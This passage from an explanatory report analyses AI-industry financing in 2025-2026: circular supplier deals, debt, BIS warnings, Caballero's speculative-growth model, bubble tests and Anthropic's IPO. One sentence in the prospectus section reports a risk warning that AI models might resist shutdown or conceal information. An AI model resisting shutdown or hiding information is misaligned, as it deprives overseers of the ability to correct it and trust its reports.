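| The developer's share price doubles | a further gain of $1 | no revenue, but cheaper money if it sells more shares |

The cloud company has now reported $1.60 of profit, although the developer may not yet have earned anything from its own customers. The cloud company has spent only 40 cents in cash and holds shares priced at $2. If the developer fails and the shares become worthless, the cloud company will have lost 40 cents overall. Its real loss would be larger if another customer would have paid cash for the same computing power.

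The cloud company's revenue is real, because the company provided a service that the developer may use to build a successful product. But the revenue is weak evidence of demand for AI, because the cloud company supplied the money the developer paid with. Like the conglomerates' earnings per share, the revenue results partly from the financing.

The gain on the shares can also be hard to check. By February 2026, Amazon valued its $8 billion investment in Anthropic at $60.6 billion. Grogan points out that this figure came from Amazon's own models rather than a market price. The same rise in valuation can appear as a loss for the developer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. About $72 billion of that came from the higher value of notes and other instruments that investors could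 convert into shares. Anthropic's operating loss, which excludes such changes, was $693 million.

Grogan claims that cloud companies started the rise in valuations by setting a high price that later investors used as their starting point. This may be partly true of the early rounds, but four investment firms that do not sell computing power led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026. Grogan also argued in March 2026 that the financing behind these valuations was collapsing. Two months later, Anthropic's valuation more than doubled.

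### Why suppliers join, and how their shares reacted

A supplier may join such a deal to win a large customer, share in that customer's success or keep a rival from supplying it. AMD and Amazon also had reason to want the publicity of a leading developer's order, because both were trying to show that their chips could replace Nvidia's. Suppliers do not always ask for control in return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners".

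Suppliers can also profit if the announcement raises their own share price. The table gives approximate closing prices around three announcements in 2025.

| Supplier and date of the rise | Price before | Price after | One-day rise | Price at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 10 September | $242 | $328 | 36% | $195 |
| AMD, 6 October | $165 | $204 | 24% | $214 |
| Broadcom, 13 October | $325 | $357 | 10% | $346 |

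Oracle, which rents out data centres, reported $455 billion of contracted future revenue, and the *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI accounted for about $300 billion of new orders. Oracle's market value rose by roughly $240 billion in a day, but by mid-November it had lost the entire gain, as investors worried about how much Oracle would have to borrow and whether OpenAI could pay. AMD's gain had grown by the end of the year. Broadcom, which agreed to develop chips with OpenAI, kept about two-thirds of its gain.

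These figures do not isolate the effect of OpenAI. Oracle announced other contracts at the same time, and technology shares generally recovered on the day of Broadcom's announcement after falling sharply the previous Friday. Year-end prices also reflected later news. Still, a 24% rise in one day is hard to explain without the AMD deal.

AMD's shareholders gained about $63 billion that day, even though the company had promised OpenAI warrants for up to a tenth of its shares. Investors already knew about the warrants, so the new share price took into account the shares AMD might have to give OpenAI. The next February, AMD gave similar warrants to Meta.

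Announcing a deal can raise a supplier's market value even if the deal never happens. When Nvidia announced its letter of intent, its market value rose by about $170 billion in a day, more than the $100 billion it proposed to invest. A supplier's managers therefore have a reason to make deals with the developer that investors expect to win, even if they have no opinion about who will. If several suppliers did this, that developer would get more computing power on better terms, which would help it win.

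Companies that do business with an AI developer can also see their shares fall when investors start to doubt the developer. In January 2026, Microsoft revealed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future revenue, and Microsoft's shares fell 10% the next day. Microsoft also reported slower cloud growth and heavy spending in the same results, so OpenAI was only one possible cause. In February, Oracle said it planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half of it from shares and securities linked to shares. By then its share price had fallen well below where it was before the September announcement, so the brief rise did little to reduce the cost of raising that money.

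### From retained profits to debt

The largest technology companies used to pay for most of their investment from profits. According to the BIS, the five largest were on course to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026, which was more than their earnings and spare cash could comfortably support. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies raised $243 billion by selling bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023.

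They also borrowed through private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) estimates that such loans to AI companies grew from almost nothing to over $200 billion in about a decade and could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The paper defines AI companies broadly, including firms in cloud computing and large-scale data analysis.

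Some borrowing hardly appears in the technology companies' own accounts. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) sets out the usual steps:

1. A technology company and outside investors create a separate company to own a data centre. The technology company typically keeps a minority stake.
2. The new company borrows most of the construction cost from private credit funds and other large investors.
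3. The technology company signs a long lease and may guarantee part of the data centre's value.
4. The rent repays the lenders.

The technology company has a long-term obligation much like a debt, but reports it mostly as rent. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing". According to Insurance Journal (2026), Meta helped make the method popular. In October 2025, Meta and the fund manager Blue Owl announced a $27 billion venture to build a data centre in Louisiana, with Meta owning 20% of the venture and renting the site.

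Funding feedback involves lenders as well as the people who buy a developer's shares. Lenders will finance a data centre if a reliable company has promised to rent it, and a developer's promise is believable if investors are likely to keep funding the developer. Oracle can borrow to build for OpenAI partly because lenders expect OpenAI to pay, and OpenAI needs to raise more money to pay Oracle. A fall in OpenAI's valuation could therefore make it harder for Oracle to borrow, which would leave OpenAI with less computing power.

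Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees found that private lenders charged AI companies almost the same as other borrowers. AI companies paid about 6.2 percentage points above a standard interest rate, and other borrowers paid about 6.1. They thought this conflicted with the high share prices of AI companies, and suggested that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future earnings. However, the loan rates and share prices may be compatible, because only shareholders gain from extraordinary success. A company with an ordinary chance of failure and a small chance of enormous profits could pay a normal interest rate and still have very expensive shares.

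Repayment depends on demand growing for years. Matsuoka calculates that use of AI models would have to roughly double every year for four years to support the announced data centres, and that the price of the best models would have to hold up. He puts the chance of a crash at 25%, which is a judgement rather than a measured probability.

### The BIS warnings of 2026

The warnings became stronger during the year. In January, Aldasoro and two co-authors, giving their own views rather than the BIS's, thought the risks to the economy and the financial system appeared moderate. Investment in data centres and chip factories was about 1% of US national income, similar to the shale oil boom of the 2010s and half the size of the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. By June, the BIS itself was warning that disappointing returns could cause investors to withdraw suddenly and turn the boom into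 a long investment slump.

Its argument starts from the belief that only a few companies will dominate AI. Suppose five equally able companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each does best by spending $16 billion if the others do the same. Together they spend $80 billion, leaving a surplus of $20 billion. Two companies would have spent $50 billion in total. If the market turns out to be worth only $50 billion after the five have spent their money, they lose $30 billion in total, even though each company's spending was sensible given what they all expected.

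The BIS used a more detailed model of this kind, which includes debt and investments between the companies. In its pessimistic case, AI delivers half the expected productivity and some investors withdraw. As companies spend more, the surplus shrinks and can become negative. So the belief in a few winners, which draws money to the leading developers, may also lead the industry to spend more than it can earn.

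The BIS was also concerned that companies disclose little about circular deals and data-centre leases, and that several lenders might accept the same asset as security without knowing about one another. It gave the 2008 financial crisis and the brief market panic of March 2020 as precedents for a joint fall in shares and credit, and said a fall this time could be similarly disruptive. The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) put this slightly more strongly, reporting a warning of a shock as bad as 2008.

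### Did the money follow belief or revenue?

Perhaps investors paid for good models and rising sales, and expectations about who would win made little difference. Anthropic's valuation rose about 16-fold between March 2025 and May 2026, but its annualized revenue rose about 47-fold, so the ratio of valuation to revenue fell from about 60 to about 20. If growing enthusiasm had been the main cause of the higher valuation, the ratio would more likely have risen.

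The race between OpenAI and Anthropic also favours this explanation. In the rounds listed above, OpenAI had raised about $179 billion by the end of March 2026, and Anthropic about $50 billion. OpenAI's reported revenue was still higher in the first quarter, but Anthropic's more than doubled in the second, and Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's in May. Raising more money had not kept OpenAI ahead. Money was not enough for xAI either. It could afford to build one of the world's largest data centres, but its parent company then rented the data centre to a competitor.

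Investors had to fund Anthropic's early models before customers would pay for later ones. In 2023 the company had revenue of $41 million and an operating loss of $551 million, yet investors valued it at more than 350 times that revenue. Its operating losses from 2023 to 2025 totaled $11.6 billion, more than twice its revenue over the same period. By the first half of 2026 the operating loss had fallen to about 4% of revenue, but the company still needed outside money or much higher sales to meet its future commitments.

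The two explanations therefore fit different stages. Investors financed the early models on belief, and revenue then gave them a better reason to pay more. Even the early belief may have been an accurate judgement of the founders' ability, in which case investors both recognised a likely winner and made its success possible. These two effects were also hard to separate in the start-up studies, and they are harder to separate here because only a handful of developers have raised money on this scale.

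Comparing how an economic shock affects different developers could separate the effect of money from the effect of quality. A sudden rise in interest rates would hurt a developer that was about to raise money more than one that had just done so. If the two were equally good beforehand and funding itself matters, the one that still had to raise money should later have less computing power, weaker models and slower growth. Chen used economic shocks in a similar way to study smaller start-ups.

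The timing of sales could also help show whether money or model quality matters more to a developer's revenue. If revenue jumps when a new data centre opens, without a new model or a price cut, then a lack of computing power was holding sales back, and money fixed the shortage. If revenue jumps only when a better model appears, quality matters more, though money may have helped make the model better.

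A third test would be whether businesses move to a rival when a developer's valuation falls but its models, prices and service stay the same. If they did, they would be responding to investors' confidence, as Subrahmanyam and Titman's model predicts. If they didn't, the valuation probably mattered to them much less than the product did.

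## 2026: can an overvaluation of AI build what it prices?

Investors may be paying too much for AI companies, but the data centres they finance will still exist if share prices fall. Keynes argued similarly in 1931 that the construction boom of 1925 to 1929 had greatly enriched the world even though some of the investment was unwise. In the July revision of *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, the economist Ricardo Caballero (2026) argues that a temporary overvaluation of AI can make an economy permanently richer if companies build enough before investors recognise their mistake.

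### Two economies that can both last

The model describes a whole economy with two groups of people. Workers spend their wages and own nothing. Capitalists own all the capital, such as factories, offices and data centres, and live on the income from it.

Investment depends on valuation. Let K be the amount of capital, and let q be the market value of existing capital divided by the cost of replacing it. Firms build more when q is high:

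growth rate of K = ψ log q − δ

Here δ is the proportion of capital that wears out each year, and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to valuation. In Caballero's numerical example, ψ is 0.4 and δ is 0.05. Capital then grows by 2.3% a year if q is 1.20, stays constant if q is 1.133, and shrinks by 5% a year if q is 1.

Each addition of capital normally earns less than the last, because the same number of workers must operate more machines. AI capital does some of the workers' tasks, so it adds labour as well as equipment. Over a certain range, firms expand AI and ordinary machinery together, and the income from each unit of capital stops falling. It starts to fall again when firms run out of data, electricity or ways to use AI. The owners of capital receive the income from the tasks AI takes over, so the workers' share of total income shrinks.

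Capitalists also value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger part of their income as they get richer. If their wealth W is constant, they consume exactly the return on it, so c = RW. The return they require is R = ρ − θc, where ρ measures their impatience and θ the strength of their desire for wealth. Replacing c with RW gives

R = ρ/(1 + θW)

With ρ at 0.07 and θ at 1, capitalists require a return of about 3.0% when their wealth is 1.30 and 2.6% when it is 1.74. Caballero calls this a funding feedback too, but he means cheaper funding for the whole economy, not for one highly valued company.

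Capital can stay constant only if each unit earns enough to replace what wears out and give capitalists the return they require. The table shows this calculation for the example.

| Capital | What each unit pays a year | What it must pay | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.0911 | 0.0911 | The economy can stay here without AI |
| 1.19 | 0.0890 | 0.0904 | Capital shrinks |
| 1.28 | 0.0890 | 0.0890 | Tipping point |
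| 1.44 | 0.0890 | 0.0868 | Capital grows |
| 1.53 | 0.0856 | 0.0856 | The economy can stay here with AI |

Capital that drifts slightly from 1.15 or 1.53 returns, but capital that drifts from 1.28 keeps moving away. The high-capital economy can last even though each unit of capital pays less, because its wealthier owners accept a lower return. If capitalists did not save more as they got richer, they would require a payment of 0.136 at every level of capital, and the economy would have only one resting point.

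The high-capital economy has a third more capital than the low-capital one and produces 11% more. But q is 1.133 in both, so the overvaluation is always temporary. Caballero chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to match a real economy. The AI in his example does at most as much work as 7% of the human workforce.

### An error that lasts long enough

Investors who correctly foresee returns will not take the economy from 1.15 to 1.53, because capital would earn too little on the way to the tipping point to give them a reason to bid up its price. If they bid it up anyway, the high prices could continue only if capitalists eventually gave up all consumption or kept paying more for capital than its income could justify. Caballero's proof assumes certain patterns in how prices and capital move together, and he checked those patterns in the numerical example.

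A mistaken belief about returns can get the economy past the tipping point. If capitalists believe that capital will earn an extra return x every year, they will accept a lower actual return, (ρ − x)/(1 + θW). In the example, x starts at 5 percentage points, so they would accept about 0.066. Capital earns 0.0911 in the low state, so they bid up its price and investment speeds up.

The extra return never arrives, and investors gradually lower their expectations. After t years, the extra return they expect is

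x = x₀/(1 + h₀t)

where x₀ is the initial error and h₀ is how quickly investors learn at first. Caballero compares slow learners (h₀ = 0.05) with fast ones (h₀ = 1).

| Years since the boom began | Extra return slow learners expect | Extra return fast learners expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 4.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 0.5 points |
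| 20 | 2.5 points | 0.2 points |

If investors learn slowly, capital passes 1.28 while they are still optimistic. After that, correct expectations are enough to support further investment, so the overvaluation can disappear while capital continues towards 1.53. If investors learn fast, their optimism becomes too weak before capital reaches 1.28. Valuations then drop suddenly, firms no longer replace all the capital that wears out, and capital slides back to 1.15.

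An error of just 0.29 percentage points could start the process if it never faded, but capital might then grow very slowly. Even if capitalists invested all their income, capital would take just over four years to grow from 1.15 to 1.28, so no amount of initial enthusiasm can make the process succeed if investors learn quickly enough.

In the model, investors learn slowly when they start out very confident or when the evidence is unclear. The BIS wants companies to disclose more about their AI deals, but if AI investors are making the kind of mistake Caballero describes, clearer accounts could help them learn faster and end the boom before it has built enough.

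Heavy investment also raises the interest rate during the boom, even though capital earns less than its owners expected. The rate falls below its original level only if the economy reaches the high-capital state.

### How the argument changed between January and July

Caballero's work on this subject goes back to *Speculative Growth: Hints from the U.S. Economy*, which he published with Emmanuel Farhi and Mohamad Hammour in 2006. In the paper's model, asset values, funding conditions and investment reinforce one another. The model depends on the required return falling as capital grows, and AI provides a reason for that fall by shifting income to people who save more.

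In Caballero's first version of *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (January 2026), high prices did not require investors to make a mistake. If they all expected the high-capital economy, they would pay high prices, firms would invest, and the expectation would come true. Investors could also lose confidence without any bad news about AI, and the resulting fall in prices and investment would prove them right. The ten investors deciding whether to fund one project were in a similar position.

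The January version also required that capital be neither too easy nor too hard to expand. If expansion is too easy, new supply keeps prices close to replacement cost, and valuations never rise enough to drive a boom. If it is too hard, rapid growth requires implausibly high prices. Caballero presented all this as a possibility, not as proof that AI prices were rational.

In the July version, rational investors who start in the low-capital economy stay there. Caballero also replaced the January version's approximate rule, which based capitalists' consumption on their wealth, with a requirement that they consume only what is left after investment.

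The two versions differ on whether an investor who buys at boom prices can earn the return she expects. In January's version she can, provided everyone stays confident, but in July's she cannot, because the extra return doesn't exist. Her belief in that return can help build a richer economy, but it is still false, so it is not self-fulfilling in Merton's sense.

### Who bears the losses

In Caballero's July model, capitalists bear all the losses. They buy at inflated prices and earn a lower return than they expected. They also consume less during the boom, because more of the economy's output goes into investment. If the transition succeeds, they end up wealthier and can consume about 12% more than at the start. Whether that makes up for the earlier sacrifice depends on how overvalued capital was and how long the boom lasted.

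If the boom succeeds, workers' wages in the example rise by 3.5%, although their share of total income falls from 67% to 62%. If it fails, wages return to their original level.

This result depends on what the model leaves out. Its workers have no pensions invested in shares, they never become unemployed, and AI affects all of them equally. Nobody borrows, so a fall in prices cannot bankrupt a lender. All capitalists hold the same belief, so none of them can sell to someone more optimistic. In a real boom, an early investor might sell at the top and leave the loss to a pension fund.

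### The economy can gain while the favourite loses

The model treats all AI capital as if it belonged to one large company, so it cannot show that the company investors favour will beat its rivals. A high share price helps only the company that can sell those shares, unlike a lower interest rate, which helps every borrower.

Suppose a developer sells overvalued shares, builds a data centre for $10 billion and then goes bankrupt. A competitor buys the data centre for $4 billion and uses it to run better models. The boom has left the economy a useful data centre, but the developer's shareholders have lost everything. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 is a milder case, in which money raised to develop Grok paid for a data centre that now runs Claude.

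So the July model supports one step of funding feedback, that high valuations lead to more investment, and gives a reason the investment might last. Whether the company that raised the money will also be the one that profits is a separate question.

### Can good news about AI make its shares fall?

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued that stock prices can boom and crash without anyone making a mistake. When few businesses use a new technology, investors can protect themselves against its failure by owning other shares. If the whole economy is about to adopt it, other shares no longer protect them, so they require a higher return to bear the risk.

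Suppose investors expect a company to pay them $1,000 in ten years and require a return of 6% a year. They will pay $558 for it today. Good news about the company's technology then raises the expected payment to $1,300, but also makes it likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, so investors now require 12% a year. The company is now worth $419, a fall of 25%.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, traced this result to an unrealistic assumption. In Pástor and Veronesi's simpler model, the economy can adopt the technology only on one date, fixed in advance. Shortly before that date, a little good news can change the likely outcome from "never" to "now", so the required return jumps. If the economy can adopt the technology at any time, good news only brings the expected date somewhat closer, so the required return rises less.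 For instance, the expected payment might rise to $1,100 and the required return to 6.5%, raising the company's value to $586.

Pástor and Veronesi also solved a version with free timing and reported that it behaved much like the simpler one. However, they looked at share prices relative to the accounting value of companies' assets. Gutierrez and Ready found that this ratio fell because investors expected unusually high productivity to drift back towards normal. But the assets grew faster than the ratio shrank, so share prices kept rising. With free timing, none of the 16 combinations of the most important assumptions that Gutierrez and Ready tried produced a bubble around the typical adoption date. They could produce one only with assumptions they considered implausible.

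If Pástor and Veronesi's mechanism causes a crash, companies' profits should still be improving as their shares fall. Gutierrez and Ready found the opposite in the dot-com crash, when the profitability of highly priced Nasdaq companies fell along with their shares. The share prices and profitability of companies held by five AI investment funds rose together between October 2022 and December 2025. One survey suggested that about 70% of firms were using AI by the end of that period, so the mechanism should perhaps have begun to push prices down.

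Gutierrez and Ready admit that nobody can measure exactly how likely economy-wide adoption is. Rising profits do not show that demand from outside the industry is driving the boom, because chip makers, which AI funds commonly hold, earn much of their profit from AI companies' spending.

Pástor and Veronesi proposed a different explanation in 2006, which this criticism does not affect. Uncertainty about growth can raise a share's value. If a share will pay $1 next year and investors require a 10% return, it is worth $20 if the payment grows by 5% a year. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share is worth either $12.50 or $50, an average of $31.25. Its price will fall sharply if growth turns out to be 2%, even though $31.25 was a reasonable price beforehand.

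### Statistical tests for a bubble

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, looked for bubbles in the share prices themselves. Their test estimates how strongly one day's price depends on the previous day's. An estimate of 1 means the price wanders without building on its earlier moves, while an estimate above 1 means rises tend to feed on themselves, which statisticians call explosive growth. Sarkar and Wells allowed volatility to change over time, because an older version of the test assumes it is constant and can falsely indicate a bubble when prices are turbulent.

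Among 12 large technology and chip companies, the older test found explosive growth in 11 between 2022 and 2026, while the new test found it in six. The new test dated Nvidia's episode from November 2023 to September 2024. It also found episodes that began at TSMC in September 2025 and at Alphabet and Micron in October 2025, and were still going when the data ended in 2026. It found none in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026, although it detected the dot-com bubble of the 1990s.

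The evidence for individual companies is weaker than the dates suggest. The test's threshold allows a false alarm about 10% of the time, so one of the 12 companies might well cross it by chance. When Sarkar and Wells estimated the likely range of values for each company, only Micron's lay entirely above 1. An episode can also end without a crash. Nvidia's shares reached $147 in November 2024, two months after its supposed bubble had collapsed.

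Explosive growth also does not prove that investors are wrong, because a company whose expected profits are growing very quickly could show the same pattern. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, point out that calling a price excessive requires an estimate of fundamentals, which may itself be wrong. They reviewed several kinds of evidence and concluded that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. They were more worried about private AI developers, barely profitable app makers and speculative data centres than about large chip suppliers with high revenue.

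Their conclusion fits the contrast between the Nasdaq and some of its members. It also limits what we can learn about Caballero's model from the tests. We can't tell from explosive growth in Micron's shares whether investors overvalue AI capital as a whole, and they could be overvaluing it even if the index looks ordinary.

### Storm's case that the money will be lost

The economist Servaas Storm (2025) argued in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that the planned data centres will never pay for themselves. He expected AI companies to spend more than $5 trillion on them between 2026 and 2030. He cited JPMorgan's estimate that the industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return.

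Storm thought costs would rise even as the technology became more efficient. AI models process text in small pieces called tokens. According to his figures, the price of a million tokens fell from $20 in late 2022 to about $0.40 in August 2025, but a typical business query grew from about 220 tokens to 22,000, so its cost roughly doubled, from about 0.4 cents to 0.9 cents. He also doubted that larger models would become reliable enough for important work, and expected cheap Chinese models to force prices down.

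Storm's estimates of demand have held up less well. He wrote that 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users paid for it, but counted them as about 4 million people instead of 40 million. At $20 a month, they would pay $9.6 billion a year, not his figure of about $1 billion. He also applied JPMorgan's industry-wide figure of $650 billion to OpenAI alone. Above all, he expected costs to keep outrunning revenue, yet Anthropic's operating loss fell to about 4% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Businesses have been willing to pay much more than he expected, although one developer's results do not show that the whole industry can earn enough, and Anthropic's future payments are enormous.

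Storm's point about how quickly chips lose their value is a stronger challenge to Caballero, because a boom cannot leave much behind if its main product is soon out of date. Storm puts the loss at 20% to 30% a year. At 25%, equipment that cost $100 is worth $42 after three years, whereas at Caballero's 5% it would be worth $86.

The high-capital economy lasts only if AI capital earns more than it costs to replace. In Caballero's example, a unit of AI capital earns 0.089 a year, and replacing the 5% that wears out costs 0.057. If 25% wore out each year and nothing else changed, replacement would cost about 0.47, and the high-capital economy would not last. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because Caballero's 5% covers buildings and power lines as well as chips, and real chips may earn far more per dollar invested than the capital in his example.

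Some chips seem to earn enough to pay for their replacements while computing power is scarce. Anthropic's rent for Colossus 1 comes to at most $75,000 a year for each chip, and Storm gives the price of an Nvidia H100 chip as roughly $25,000. But the rent also covers the building, the network and other costs, and some of the chips may cost more than an H100. These figures also don't show whether chips will still pay for their replacements once many more data centres have opened.

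Storm also expected shortages to slow construction. A gas turbine ordered from Mitsubishi in late 2025 would not arrive until 2030. In Caballero's model, such delays make failure more likely because investors must stay optimistic for longer. But delays could also prevent the glut of computing power that Storm feared.

The two economists disagree most about who would be hurt. In Caballero's account, capitalists pay for the boom by consuming less. In Storm's, AI companies borrow, and banks and investment funds sell much of the debt to insurers, pension funds and small investors. If Storm is right, a failed boom could cause a recession, and workers could lose their jobs and savings. His account of the losses is more realistic than Caballero's, even if his forecast is wrong, because AI companies now rely heavily on loans to pay for data centres.

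### What each account predicts

| Account | What ends the boom | AI profits when prices fall | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caballero, July | Returns fall short of what investors expected | Disappointing | Lasting growth in AI capital if companies built enough, otherwise a slow decline |
| Caballero, January | Investors lose confidence, perhaps without bad news | May not have changed beforehand | A return to the low-capital economy |
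| Pástor and Veronesi, 2009 | Widespread adoption makes AI riskier to own | Still rising | A technology that the whole economy uses |
| Storm | Revenue cannot cover costs and debts | Falling or negative | Outdated chips and unpaid loans |

Gutierrez and Ready would not expect prices to fall just because adoption was becoming more likely, so in their view a crash would need another cause, such as falling profits.

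A fall in AI shares would fit every row of the table, but profits would help narrow the choice. If profits were still rising strongly, Storm's explanation would look wrong, and a loss of confidence or a higher required return would be more plausible. If profits had already disappointed investors, either Storm or Caballero's July version could be right.

One would have to watch the data centres for several years after the fall to tell Caballero's successful case from Storm's. In Caballero's, customers keep the data centres busy, and the owners can afford new chips without another wave of optimistic investors. In Storm's, the owners cannot earn enough to replace the old chips, even if bankruptcy has cleared their debts. Caballero's failed boom would look much the same as Storm's at first, because capital would shrink in both. But in Caballero's model, the same technology could have succeeded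 if investors had overvalued it for longer.

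## October to December 2026: falling AI shares and the largest listing on record

AI shares fell sharply in October and November 2026 and had recovered part of the loss by early December. Anthropic went public while prices were falling and raised more than any company had in a previous listing. Earlier funding rounds took place when money was plentiful, so the listing was the first chance to see how funding feedback works when investors are nervous.

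### Two months of falling prices

The Nasdaq Composite index closed at a record high on 6 October. Eight days later, shares in CoreWeave, which buys chips and rents out computing power, fell 15.5%. *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (Condon, 2026) reports that investors feared CoreWeave could not borrow cheaply enough to keep growing, or could not borrow enough.

AI Central (2026) attributes much of the selling that followed to technology companies' quarterly results, which showed huge spending plans but little evidence of early returns. On 22 October, an index of chip makers fell 6.7%. The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the exchange's largest companies outside finance, fell 3.5% on 30 October, ending its worst month since March 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Valuation Target Reportedly Trimmed By $150B*.

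The next day, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had lowered its fundraising target from $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Some investors had reduced their commitments, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Funding Target Cut By $10 Billion As AI Slumps*. OpenAI also sought money from wealthy individuals, and a group from the United Arab Emirates offered it an option to lease computing power as part of the deal. By 12 November, OpenAI had raised $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

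OpenAI raised less than it wanted, but on better terms than before. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the new valuation was about 47% above the one in March. OpenAI therefore gave up about a third less equity for each dollar it raised than it had eight months earlier.

In November, Democrats who had promised to restrict data centres did well in the US midterm elections. The same month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his personal conduct. His resignation worried investors in other companies too, because Nvidia helps to finance much of the industry.

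### What Anthropic's prospectus contained

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic later reported $17.0 billion for the third quarter. Quarterly growth slowed to about 47% in the third quarter, after revenue had more than doubled in the second.

Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter but probably lost money again in the third. Libnanews' *Anthropic sets its IPO at 83 dollars per share* (2026) gives an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months, and subtracting the first half's loss of $693 million leaves a third-quarter loss of about $570 million. By the same method, Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, more than in the first half.

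Most of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half came from the rising value of Anthropic's convertible notes. If an investor lends a company $1 billion through such a note, and the shares she could receive in exchange rise in value to $3 billion, the company records a $2 billion loss because it now owes her something worth $3 billion. The company pays out no cash, but existing shareholders bear a cost because they will own less of the company after the exchange.

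Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

It had also promised to spend far more than that. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) lists the largest agreements:

| Supplier | Commitment | Ends |
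|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | not given |
| Google | about $114.5 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |

Estimates of the total depend on what they include. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) puts fixed or minimum payments up to June 2030 at $265.6 billion or more. Condon gives $900 billion for all leases and other deals, with $70 billion due in the next twelve months. That $70 billion is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter rate, so sales must grow to cover the computing bill.

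Buyers of the shares would have little control over the company. A single share owned jointly by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a separate trust elects most of the board, according to Anthropic. The prospectus also warned that AI models might try to resist shutdown or conceal information (Saini and Wang, 2026, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*). People bought the shares anyway, but this is weak evidence that they accepted the danger, because prospectuses list many risks and many buyers may have treated the warning as a formality.

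### The sale at $83 a share

Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares for $70 to $78 each. On 18 November it set the price at $83 and increased the offering to 980 million shares, worth about $81.3 billion. Orders were more than six times the supply, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Could Set AI Boom's Price as Bubble Fears Grow* (2026). That figure may overstate demand, since investors who expect to receive only part of their order have a reason to ask for more than they want.

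The banks that managed the sale also had an option to buy another 147 million shares at $83, according to Anthropic (2026). Banks typically sell these extra shares to investors at the start. If the market price then stays above the offer price, they use the option to obtain the shares they owe. If it falls below, they buy the shares in the market, which supports the price but raises no money for the company. Anthropic's shares stayed above $83 for the first two days, and the banks used the whole option, which raised another $12.2 billion for Anthropic.

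The option raised the total to $93.5 billion, above the record of $85.7 billion that SpaceX set in June. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of this, before fees, and the founders received the rest.

In a separate private placement, technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares. They included its suppliers Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Nvidia had agreed to buy about $10 billion. The placement was therefore partly circular financing. But it supplied only about 22% of the roughly $118 billion that Anthropic raised, and the buyers paid the same price as outside investors. In total, Anthropic sold about 8% of the company at the $1.5 trillion valuation, much the same share as in its earlier rounds.

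### The first eight trading days

Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on 19 November, then fell 9% on 20 November, to about $88. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom* that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3% that day and the S&P 500 fell 3.7%. Nvidia, CoreWeave and AMD each lost at least 10%.

On Monday, Nvidia gave Huang his job back and its shares rose 31%, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Anthropic's shares hardly moved. On Tuesday they fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91, below the offer price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). By then Anthropic had received its money and the banks had used the option, so they had no more shares to buy back.

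The shares then rose for four straight trading days and closed at $110.76 on 1 December, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Nvidia was still about 34% below its October record. But on 2 December the Nasdaq 100 fell as investors moved from AI shares into safer ones, according to *Wall Street Schluss* (2026).

### Did money move towards the leader?

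If investors had simply moved their money from weaker companies to the apparent winner, Anthropic's terms should have held up while OpenAI's got worse. The table compares what the two companies hoped for with what they got. The last row uses each company's own adjusted measure, which leaves out some costs. Anthropic's figure is based on the 11% margin that the blogger thezvi gives in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

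| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation under discussion in October | $1.4 trillion | about $2 trillion |
| Valuation at the sale | $1.25 trillion | about $1.5 trillion |
| Money sought | $30 billion | $75 billion to $100 billion |
| Money raised | $15 billion by 12 November | about $118 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
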